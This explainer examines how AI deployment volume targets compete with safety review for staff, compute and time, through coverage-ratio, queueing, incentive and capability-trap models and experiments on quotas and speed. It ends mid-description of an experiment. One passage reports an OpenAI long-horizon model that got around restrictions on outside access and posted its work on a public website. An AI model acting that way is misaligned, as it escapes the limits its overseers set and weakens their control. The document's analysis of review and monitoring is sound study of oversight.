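# How performance targets for deployment volume affect the resources available for safety review

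## What volume targets and safety review are, and where they compete

A volume target is a goal for how much an organisation deploys, measured in users, hours of use, outputs, decisions or launches, or as the share of its work that it does with artificial intelligence (AI). Safety review is any check meant to find and stop harm, before release or during use, whether people or software carry it out. Companies that build AI systems usually have both, and so do many of the firms and public bodies that use them. They set targets because volume brings income, market position or savings, and they pay for review because laws, customers and their own published commitments call for it. Targets and review draw on the same budget, staff and time, so a decision about the target often affects review, even if nobody mentions safety when making it. Patent offices, hospitals and space agencies faced this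 conflict long before AI companies did.

### Forms of volume target

The most familiar targets are for numbers of users. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT, its chatbot, to have one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025 and fell short, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Missed goals for new users and sales added to worries inside the company about whether it could support its spending on infrastructure.

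Weekly active users is an engagement metric, a measure of how often or how long people use a product. A metric becomes a target only when someone sets a figure that the organisation is supposed to reach. The choice of metric matters for review. Fortune (2026) reported that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had more than tripled with the release of a new model, while the amount of text Codex processed each week had grown fivefold. Anyone who has to check Codex's output faces an increase in work closer to fivefold.

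An organisation that uses AI to make or prepare decisions may set a target for the number of cases handled. An insurer, for example, might want its system to settle 10,000 claims a month. A developer can set a target for launches, such as one new model version every quarter, and an employer can set one for adoption, such as 80% of staff using an AI assistant every week. Adoption figures can also be measurements with no target attached. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools daily, and a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Either figure would become a target if a manager told a department to reach it.

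A volume target differs from a deadline, which sets a date for a single event, such as the release of one model, and creates pressure only until that date passes. A volume target sets an amount and tends to be renewed, so it keeps adding work for reviewers as long as it is in place. Many real goals combine the two, such as reaching a billion users by the end of the year.

A quota sets the number of cases that one worker must close in a day or a week, whereas a volume target applies to the whole organisation. Managers often divide the target into quotas for their staff, but they can also hire, automate, or narrow what they review. An experiment on people who work under quotas is therefore relevant to volume targets only where managers pass the target down as quotas.

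### Where review happens and what it uses

Review capacity is the reviewer time, computing power and calendar time an organisation has for safety review in a given period. Checks use these three resources in very different proportions.

Before release, developers and outside evaluators test a new model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. This takes specialists, many runs of the model, and weeks between the finished model and its launch. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less of access can find the obvious weaknesses through basic prompting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). They usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom testing software or rerun failed tests. Longer access ties up the developer's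 own staff. The developer may also still be changing the model in the last 20 business days before release, in which case the evaluators have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

Companies keep changing their products between model releases. They might give a chatbot memory of past conversations or open it to teenagers, and reviewers check such changes for risks to privacy or to children. Each review is small compared with the evaluation of a whole model. It takes mostly staff time and some days in the launch schedule, but the total time required grows with the number of launches.

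Monitoring during use hardly affects the launch schedule, because the product is already out. It requires computing power and people to investigate alerts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and describes efforts to detect signs of emotional distress in conversations and to notify parents about their teenagers' use. Staff can read only a small fraction of that traffic. If one user in 100,000 set off an alert each week and each alert took a person 15 minutes to review, the 9,000 weekly alerts would require 2,250 hours of work, or about 56 full-time reviewers. Every further 100 million users would require about six more. Workloads like this push companies towards automated review, in which software, often an AI model, makes decisions that people used to make. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*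 mentions that the company already uses GPT-4 for some moderation decisions.

Human approval of individual outputs is the most labour-intensive check, as when a doctor signs a note that an AI system drafted or an engineer approves its code. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that much AI regulation, including the human-oversight article of the European Union's AI Act, presumes that these reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Whether they do depends partly on the coverage ratio, which is review capacity divided by the review time that the volume requires. The required time is the number of cases multiplied by the per-item review time, which is how long one case takes to review at the depth the organisation requires. A team with 400 review hours a month and 1,000 outputs that take half an hour each has a coverage ratio of 0.8. If the outputs double and the team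 does not grow, the ratio drops to 0.4.

Below one, reviewers must leave some cases unchecked or check them less well. If they still sign everything, the result is nominal review, which the organisation records as done but which is too shallow to find the errors it is meant to catch. Naito offers the underlying inequality as a hypothesis and has not calibrated it on real institutions. Hours may not be the only constraint. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes "oversight saturation", which occurs when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) act faster than people can scrutinise them. The study adds that reviewers must also be able to understand the decisions in front of them, which extra staff would not guarantee.

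### Three ways of competing

Volume targets and safety review compete for money, staff and computing power. Engineers who could build a monitoring system can also build features that attract users, and chips that are serving customers can't run evaluations at the same time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that soaring computing costs are squeezing the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reported that OpenAI has several times told employees to drop lower-priority tasks for a single goal. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says the company reportedly disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks while its chief executive was urging staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Neither of these reports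 on OpenAI establishes that a user target caused a cut in review, and the company gave the disbanded team's responsibilities to senior staff elsewhere in the company.

Volume targets and safety review also compete for time, and a bigger budget may not help. If evaluators need the result of one test before they can design the next, hiring more of them will not get the work done in a week. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release. Safety work can also take time away from growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft, and that it warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In September 2026 the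 heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI called for a slowdown in AI development to focus on safety, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The joint call suggests that a company finds it hard to give up time for safety on its own.

Volume targets and safety review also compete when a company makes the final decision on a launch. Reviewers can have enough staff and time, find a serious problem, and still be overruled for the sake of growth. Other high-risk industries try to prevent this by separating the people who assess a risk from the people who decide on it. Most AI providers have documented no equivalent, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), although some may have unpublished arrangements. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility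 for AI safety. Even a strong board does not settle who decides on a particular launch, and Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that a single OpenAI executive was to take charge of both research and safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's legal form requires it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. This structure protects safety reviewers only if their disagreement reaches the board. A revenue guardrail applies much lower in the organization. It sets in advance how much income a safety team's actions may cost the company, and the team can act within that limit but needs someone else's permission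 to exceed it, however good its evidence.

### The case that volume enlarges safety resources

Many people in the industry would say that growth and safety do not compete for a fixed budget, because volume brings in income that can pay for review. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission because it allows the company to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Revenue went from about $1.2 billion below that spending to more than $7 billion above it.

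Money on that scale could pay for a great deal of review, but executives have to decide to spend it that way, and the amount they need depends on volume. If use grows tenfold and review capacity grows fivefold, the ratio of review capacity to use falls by half, even though the company's safety budget is the largest in its history.

The other half of the case is that deployment teaches developers about safety problems. OpenAI's stated view is that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Roughly two years after opening its models to outside developers in 2020, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone. Rare faults are also more likely to appear as use grows. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations, and about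 a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million.

Past use can also improve the next round of testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts from conversations people had with earlier models, with identifying details removed. Testers keep the opening of each conversation, let the new model write the next response, and audit the result. This gives an estimate of how often the model will misbehave, which the developer can state before release and later compare with what users encounter. The method needs less manual work than tests that specialists write by hand, so reviewers can do more testing in the same amount of time.

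OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. In one of them, a model that OpenAI had built for very long tasks got around restrictions on outside access and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The model was in limited internal use under close watch, and OpenAI credits those limits for its ability to catch the problem. The episode is therefore a good argument for releasing in stages, but a weaker one for reaching a billion users quickly. By the time a rare fault appears among millions of users, it may also have hurt someone, and the company learns nothing from it unless somebody has time to notice it.

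### Four links

The claim that volume targets make AI less safe depends on four smaller claims, each of which can be true when others are false. The first is that a higher target leaves reviewers with fewer resources for the work they have to do. The second is that reviewers with fewer resources do worse reviews. The third is that worse reviews let more harm through, and the fourth is that this harm doesn't lead anyone to lower the target or raise the review budget.

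A company can raise its target and its safety budget at the same time, so an ambitious target is not evidence that safety review has lost resources. More resources also don't guarantee better review. Chan and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since it may skip checks it could perform, out of negligence or to save money. But Naito cites research in which patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity, which is good evidence that resources affect quality. It doesn't show whether a target for chatbot users reduces the time anyone has for review, or how much damage the weak patents did.

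An error that reviewers miss does not always cause harm. It may be trivial, or another safeguard may stop it. OpenAI describes layers of defence that would all have to fail before an incident occurs. An accident also does not prove that review was cursory, because careful reviewers with ample time miss things too.

Whether harm leads managers to change a volume target depends on what they can see. Naito distinguishes the errors that reviewers catch from those they miss, and notes that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 90% of these errors, so they find 18 and miss 2. If the volume triples with no added reviewers and the catch rate falls to 30%, they find 18 of the 60 errors and miss 42. A manager who follows the monthly count of errors found would see 18 both times and would have no reason to change the target.

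## Models of review under a rising volume target

The simplest model of review under pressure is an inequality between the work to be done and the time to do it. According to Naito, review is substantive only if

V × L ≤ C.

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review each one, and C is review capacity, measured in reviewer hours. The inequality holds whenever the coverage ratio, C / (V × L), is at least one.

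When the ratio falls below one, reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors. If p is the probability that an output contains an error and d is the probability that reviewers detect it, then on average they catch Vpd errors in each period and miss Vp(1 − d). The number missed can rise even while the technology improves. In Naito's example, if AI helps applicants send a review agency three times as many applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

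Better AI does not reliably shorten L either. Naito divides per-item review time into identifying what kind of statement a passage makes (fact, inference or opinion), judging it by the standard for that kind, and responding, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate models should reduce the time spent judging, though partly because reviewers who rarely find errors check less carefully. Responding takes more time as more outputs are accepted. Naito suspects that L will rise overall because reviewers are often unsure where a text came from, but nobody has measured the effect.

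### Load that compounds

Naito's main result concerns growth. Call V × L the load. If the number of outputs rises by 18% a year and the per-item review time by 10%, the load rises by about 30%, and it does so on a larger base each year. Capacity tends to grow in a straight line, because an organisation hires and trains a certain number of reviewers a year. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the load, a the capacity added each year as a fraction of the starting capacity, and s the starting capacity divided by the starting load. Proposition 1 holds that if s is above one and g is positive, the load overtakes capacity after a finite time T, the only positive solution of

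(1 + g)^T = s(1 + aT).

Taking logarithms turns the left side into T ln(1 + g), which grows at a constant rate as T increases, and the right side into ln s + ln(1 + aT), which grows more and more slowly. The left side starts lower, so the two cross exactly once.

A team that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and whose load grows by 30% a year, runs out of capacity after 2.6 years if it hires no one. If it adds a tenth of its original size every year, it lasts 3.9 years, and if it adds a fifth, it lasts about five and a half.

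Three corollaries follow. First, one-off improvements delay the crossing only briefly. With the load growing by 30% a year and no other hiring, doubling capacity postpones the crossing by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling it again adds another 2.6 years but takes twice as many new reviewers. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Second, slowing the load's growth helps more. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining, which is why Naito proposes a cap on the load an institution admits to review. Third, if a team's capacity also compounds, the load will overtake it only by growing faster.

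Naito ran the model 100,000 times, with values drawn at random from assumed ranges, to estimate how long hiring and training alone might keep up with the load. The load started at 10% to 50% of capacity, and each year outputs grew by 10% to 27% and per-item review time by 10% to 40%. Capacity gained 10% to 20% of its original level each year. In the median run, the load exceeded capacity in year five, and almost no runs stayed within capacity for 30 years. These results depend largely on the ranges. Naito had no direct evidence for the growth of per-item review time, and the inequality is still uncalibrated.

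The model also assumes that the institution does not control its submitters, such as people filing patents or sending papers to a journal. A firm with a volume target differs because it chose the target and can lower it. Naito excludes a similar case, AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, because the hospital controls its caseload and its reviewers may keep pace. An earlier preprint, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), says that output exceeds human capacity because of economic pressure, which is closer to the situation of a company trying to grow.

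The assumption that review capacity grows linearly is also doubtful for such a company. If income rises in step with use, the review budget can compound along with the load, and by the third corollary review need never fall behind. The company can also automate review. Naito objects that automated review must itself be reviewed wherever a person remains accountable for the result. This objection is strong for a patent examiner or a doctor, but weaker for monitoring chatbot conversations, where nobody expects a person to approve each reply. For a firm, then, Proposition 1 is a warning about what happens if the target compounds and the review budget does not, but it gives no reason to expect managers to let that happen.

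It would cast doubt on the inequality if an organisation ran for months with a coverage ratio well below one and its reviewers kept finding the same share of errors. Naito suggests testing for this by plotting each reviewer's workload against missed defects, wrongful approvals and later reversals, and by planting known errors from time to time. A flat line would mean that the estimate of L was too high, or that time was not what limited the reviewers. If better tools shortened L as fast as V grew, the load would not grow and Proposition 1 would not apply.

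### One reviewer and a queue

Delay can become a problem before the coverage ratio reaches one. Suppose a company has one safety reviewer who works 40 hours a week, and each launch needs four hours of review. Eight launches a week take up 80% of the reviewer's time. Launches do not arrive at even intervals, however, and some reviews run long, so a new launch often has to wait. The standard formula for a queue with a single server, where both arrivals and review times vary at random, gives an average wait of

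review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. At eight launches a week, that is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 16 working hours.

Now the company raises its target by a fifth, to an average of 9.6 launches a week. The reviewer is busy 96% of the time and the coverage ratio is 1.04, so the available hours still slightly exceed the hours needed. The average wait is 4 × 0.96 / 0.04, or 96 working hours (nearly two and a half weeks). Multiplying the arrival rate by the wait gives an average queue of about 23 launches, up from about three.

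At 12 launches a week, review requires 48 hours of work but only 40 are available, so the coverage ratio is 0.83. Two launches a week can go unreviewed, or each of the 12 can get 3 hours 20 minutes. If the reviewer insists on four hours for every launch and the company waits for the result, the queue grows by two launches a week while the target remains in place.

How long launches wait depends on how irregular the work is. If every review took exactly four hours, the average waits at eight and 9.6 launches would halve, and if launches also arrived at even intervals, none would wait at all. A company can therefore keep a reviewer almost fully busy without much delay if it spreads its launches out, but not if it sends them all to review in the last week of the quarter.

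At 9.6 launches, product teams used to waiting two days wait more than two weeks, and they will press for faster reviews. The reviewer can bring the average wait back to 16 hours by cutting each review from four hours to about 3 hours 26 minutes. Every launch still gets a review and the dashboard shows no backlog, but each review has lost a seventh of its time even though the team had enough hours to do the work properly. A company that watches only its coverage ratio would miss this, because the ratio does not account for how long people are willing to wait.

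### Saturation before the hours run out

In both calculations, the reviewer works equally well in every hour. In their account of oversight saturation, Reid and colleagues describe how scrutiny can weaken when AI agents send people a fast stream of actions to approve. Reviewers come to trust automated output and stop forming their own picture of the task (automation bias). Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the output. In the inequality, automation bias and fatigue lower d even when the hours suffice, while the loss of skill lowers C, and extra hours next month won't restore it.

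Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can last a long time before any particular failure gets through. They recommend capping each reviewer's load separately for each risk level and tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or override. Most of these measures are ambiguous. Approvals would speed up and overrides would fall if reviewers had stopped reading, but also if the AI system had improved. Planted errors help distinguish between these explanations. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people review past cases with ample time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If reviewers caught just as much under their normal load, saturation would not be the problem.

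When the load passes the maximum, they advise slowing the system down, pausing its less important agents or adding reviewers. Slowing the system or pausing agents reduces volume, so an organisation that adopted the rule in full would put its reviewers' limits ahead of its target.

### Paying for what can be counted

A manager who notices a queue can hire more staff or lower the target. Economists attribute the failure to do either partly to what an employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with two duties, one easy to measure and one hard. A factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces but of lower quality. A teacher paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. Paying for results makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention towards what the employer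 measures.

Suppose a team leader divides her effort between launches, which her employer counts, and careful review, which it can't measure. She receives a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The best bonus from the employer's point of view is

α = (B₁ − B₂K₁₂/K₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on launches and on review, respectively. K is the team leader's own cost of effort (Holmstrom and Milgrom write C, which already stands for capacity here). K₁₁ and K₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it, and K₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. The term r is her dislike of risk, and σ² is the random noise in the measure of output. Larger values of either shrink the bonus, because noise makes her pay depend on luck.

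The important term, B₂K₁₂/K₂₂, is the value of the review lost when the bonus draws effort towards launches. In an example where K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1, K₁₂ is 0.5, the noise is zero and extra effort on launches is worth 1, the best bonus would be 1 if it had no effect on review. It falls to 0.5 if extra effort on review is worth as much as extra effort on launches. If review effort is worth twice as much, the employer should pay no bonus, and if it is worth three times as much, the employer should charge her for each launch. The formula applies only if she does some careful review without being paid for it, for example out of professional pride.

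Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case in which an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus, however small, then draws all effort to the measured task, so the best contract is a fixed salary, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

In this model the employer values review and knows how staff will respond to incentives, so it would reward volume weakly or not at all. A company that rewards volume strongly must differ from the model in some way. It may be able to measure review well, or it may have misjudged how its staff would respond. It may also place a low value on review because its customers or the public would bear the harm, in which case its incentives were bound to lead staff to neglect review.

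Alternatively, different people could do the two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. This supports having a salaried safety team whose pay does not depend on growth. The problem remains, however, because an executive above both teams decides how many people each one gets, and that executive still has one duty that is easy to measure and one that is not.

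Their evidence comes from the contracts firms use. Fast-food franchisees, who own their businesses, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show how much quality falls when an employer gets the incentives wrong.

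More reliable AI may make the problem worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that improvements in AI can worsen the economic incentives for oversight, so that organisations overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing. Naito cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. One reason is that when errors are rare, an employer has little chance of noticing that a reviewer has stopped reading. A reviewer who approves 100 outputs a week without reading them lets through five errors a week if one output in 20 is faulty, but only about one error every 20 weeks if one in 2,000 is faulty.

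The argument reverses when K₁₂ is negative, meaning that effort on either launches or review makes the other easier, perhaps because the same automated tests serve both. With K₁₂ at −0.5 and equal values, the best bonus in the example rises to 1.5. Applying the multitask model to safety review would therefore be harder to justify if staff with larger volume bonuses checked at least as carefully as before, with nobody monitoring the quality of their checks. The model would also be a weaker explanation of poor review if teams on flat salaries cut their checks just as much when the target rose.

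### A standard that falls with the workload

Review can also become shallower without any bonus. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, modelled how quality erodes in service work and fitted the model to data from a lending centre at a British bank. Employees with more customers than they can serve properly may work longer hours or spend less time on each customer. If they spend less time for long enough, they come to see the shorter time as normal. This standard does not recover as readily when demand eases, so a temporary shortage of staff can lower it permanently.

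Updating the per-item review time from time sheets can hide a shortfall in review time. The reviewer with 12 launches a week has 3 hours 20 minutes for each. After a few months, the company takes that figure from the time sheets and enters it in its planning figures as the per-item review time. The coverage ratio rises from 0.83 to exactly one, although nothing has improved. If launches then fall to ten a week, the reviewer appears to have more than six spare hours. A manager could use these figures to justify cutting the post to part-time or raising the target back to 12. An organisation can guard against this by fixing L according to what a review has to find and changing it only when tests with planted errors show that a shorter review finds as much.

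The standard can erode this way without bad faith or any pressure from management beyond the volume itself. This model is the easiest of these to test. If review times and detection rates returned to their earlier levels soon after a rush ended, the standard had not eroded. If review times fell but reviewers still caught the same share of planted errors, they had become more efficient.

### The capability trap

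Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why managers may draw the wrong lesson from such a decline instead of correcting it. They developed their model from more than a dozen case studies over ten years, in industries that included telecommunications, chemicals and cars. It begins with a throughput goal, a form of volume target, such as the number of insurance claims to process or new products to launch in a quarter.

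Output depends on how many hours people work and how much the process yields per hour, which is its capability. Capability builds up when people spend time on maintenance, training and the causes of recurring faults, and it decays when they stop. Managers who miss their goal can press for more work or invest in capability. More work raises output at once, while investment takes months to raise something simple, such as a machine's yield, and can take several years to have an effect in product development.

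Once staff have given up their breaks and evenings, they can find more hours for production only by cutting the time they spend on improvement. Capability does not fall as soon as they skip maintenance, so the cut looks harmless and output rises for a while. Then capability decays and the shortfall returns, larger than before. Managers apply more pressure and staff cut the remaining improvement time, a cycle that Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. In their simulations of a hypothetical process, working harder improves performance at first but later worsens it, and investing in improvement does the reverse.

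A safety reviewer can fall into the same trap. Suppose the reviewer with eight launches a week spends 32 hours reviewing them and the other eight updating automated tests. When the target rises to ten launches, the reviewer spends all 40 hours on reviews and completes all ten. Some months later the tests are out of date and the reviewer has to check by hand what they used to cover, so each launch takes five hours. The reviewer can again complete only eight launches in 40 hours, and now has no time left to update the tests. The target has caused L to rise. Naito's model would not capture this effect because it treats the growth of L as given.

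Managers see the increase in output but not what workers gave up to achieve it. In Repenning and Sterman's illustration, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the same belief gives the manager a reason to apply more pressure. Staff make the error harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first. This pressure weakens the fourth link, from harm back to the target, because the people who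 could change the target do not hear about the problems.

The trap is avoidable. Where improvement programmes succeeded, leaders often put the hours saved by higher productivity into further improvement. The evidence is limited, because the case studies rest largely on interviews and company records and concern yield, cost and speed more than safety. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, proposes the same explanation for the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and for troubles in American health care, which would make the theory much more relevant to safety.

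Evidence against the theory would include an organisation that cut maintenance and training for years without losing capability, or managers who still blamed lazy workers when they could see exactly which hours staff had given up. The trap also depends on delay. If a coding agent could rebuild a neglected set of tests in a day, a reviewer could escape the trap much more easily than the product developers in these case studies could.

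### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than staff will accept if it crosses the second. The third boundary is the limit of safe operation. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safe operation unless something counters them.

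An accident can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk. People vary how they work from day to day and keep the variations that save money or effort. In a system with several layers of defence, someone who weakens one layer usually sees no effect because the others still hold. Each shortcut may be reasonable given what the person taking it can see, but an accident happens when several coincide, taken by people who know little of each other's work. Rasmussen therefore saw limited use in blaming the last person who made a mistake, and preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and teach people how to work near it.

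A volume target strengthens the push for efficiency. It also increases reviewers' workload, which gives them their own reason to look for shortcuts. An AI company that relies on pre-release testing, automated filters and monitoring during use has the kind of layered defences Rasmussen described. The team responsible for each layer can reduce its checks, assuming the other layers will catch what it misses.

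The account is qualitative and gives no equation for the speed of the drift, which makes it hard to refute. After any accident, an investigator can find a series of small compromises and present them as drift, but organisations that never had an accident make small compromises too. A fair test would need to measure safety at regular intervals before any accident, for example by tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If that share stayed level through years of rising targets, or rose as often as it fell, and nobody was working to maintain it, there would be no drift to explain. An accident that followed one abrupt decision, such as closing a review team, would need a different explanation.

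These models can be hard to tell apart while a target is rising, since all of them allow review to get worse, but they differ more in what should happen when the target comes down. If reviewers were only short of time, detection should recover as soon as the workload fits within capacity. If a bonus was drawing their effort away, detection should stay low until the bonus is removed. If standards had slipped, reviewers would have time to spare but keep their reviews as short as they were under the higher target. In a capability trap, reviewers would use the spare time but find little more until the company had rebuilt the tests and retrained the staff. A company would have a good chance of identifying its problem if it recorded review times and planted errors for reviewers to find before, during and after a busy period.

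## Controlled experiments on quotas, speed and checking

An experimenter can randomly assign some people a goal or a deadline and others none, then compare the quality of their work. Any difference probably comes from the goal or the deadline. These experiments mainly provide evidence about the second link, from resources to the quality of review. Few involve safety reviewers, so most of the evidence comes from students, factory workers, doctors and, more recently, AI models.

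### Goals and bonuses for quantity

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 undergraduates to make words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. The researchers told 57 students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words a round, which only the best performers in a pilot study had reached. The other 53 had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it. Afterwards the students had dictionaries and plenty of time to check their own work, and they reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They thought their reports were anonymous, but the researchers could match each report to a workbook.

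About 10% of the students without a goal overstated their results at least once, compared with 23% of those with an unpaid goal and 30% of those with a paid goal. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant. False claims were most common when students had made exactly eight words, one short of the goal. In those cases, they claimed nine words 15% of the time without a goal, 34% with an unpaid goal and 48% with a paid one. The goals did not significantly raise the number of valid words students made.

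A reviewer who has to close ten cases a day and has finished nine may be similarly tempted to record the tenth as reviewed without properly reviewing it. That would be nominal review, and it would not show in the daily count. But the students risked nothing by lying and harmed nobody else, and they had only one minute, so they had little chance to reach the goal by working harder. Schweitzer and colleagues expect a weaker effect where other people can see the work.

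In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that paying workers for output their employer can count draws effort away from aspects of the job it can't count. They studied 126 workers who did simple packing and assembly jobs at five Chinese makers of clocks and electronics. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products, without recording who had made them. After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target and about a day with only a letter of encouragement. Half, chosen at random, got the bonus first. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit.

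Output rose by 9% over the baseline with the letter and by 26% with the bonus. The average defect rate was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Quality fell mainly among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues' 2018 article reports the same distinction. Salaried safety reviewers are more like the workers on a flat wage, so a new bonus for speed could affect them strongly.

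The effect seems to depend on whether managers can see quality. An earlier experiment by Hossain and List, in one of the same factories, found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see it. The 97% figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects and the researchers had to adjust the zeros before they could estimate percentages. Even after subtracting the defects, the factories got more good products with the bonus. This benefits a maker of wall clocks, but a safety team would be worse off if the harm from a single missed fault outweighs the benefit of many extra reviews.

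### Reading scans at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues set the pace of work directly, instead of offering a bonus that lets people choose how much to hurry. Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting* (2015) reports that they had five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and a different 12 at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

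Such a difference is unlikely to be due to chance if each reading counts as a separate observation, but the 120 readings came from only five people. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an average workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two other authors, Muroff and Berlin, warned against generalising from a few radiologists reading a few scans.

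A comparison of past cases suggests instead that speed has little effect on errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with reporting errors and 25.0 minutes on comparable scans without them. The times for X-rays were also close. However, these radiologists set their own pace. If difficult scans take longer and also cause more errors, the extra time would hide any harm from hurrying. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning the speed.

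The pilot also tested a very large change, cutting the time per case by half. A fixed team that has to handle a fifth more cases loses only a sixth of its time per case. Because the pilot tested only two speeds, it can't show whether errors rise steadily as time shrinks or stay level until reviewers reach some limit.

### Checking AI output against the clock

Reviewers can miss AI errors even when nobody has changed their pace. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced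 readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) added time pressure. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

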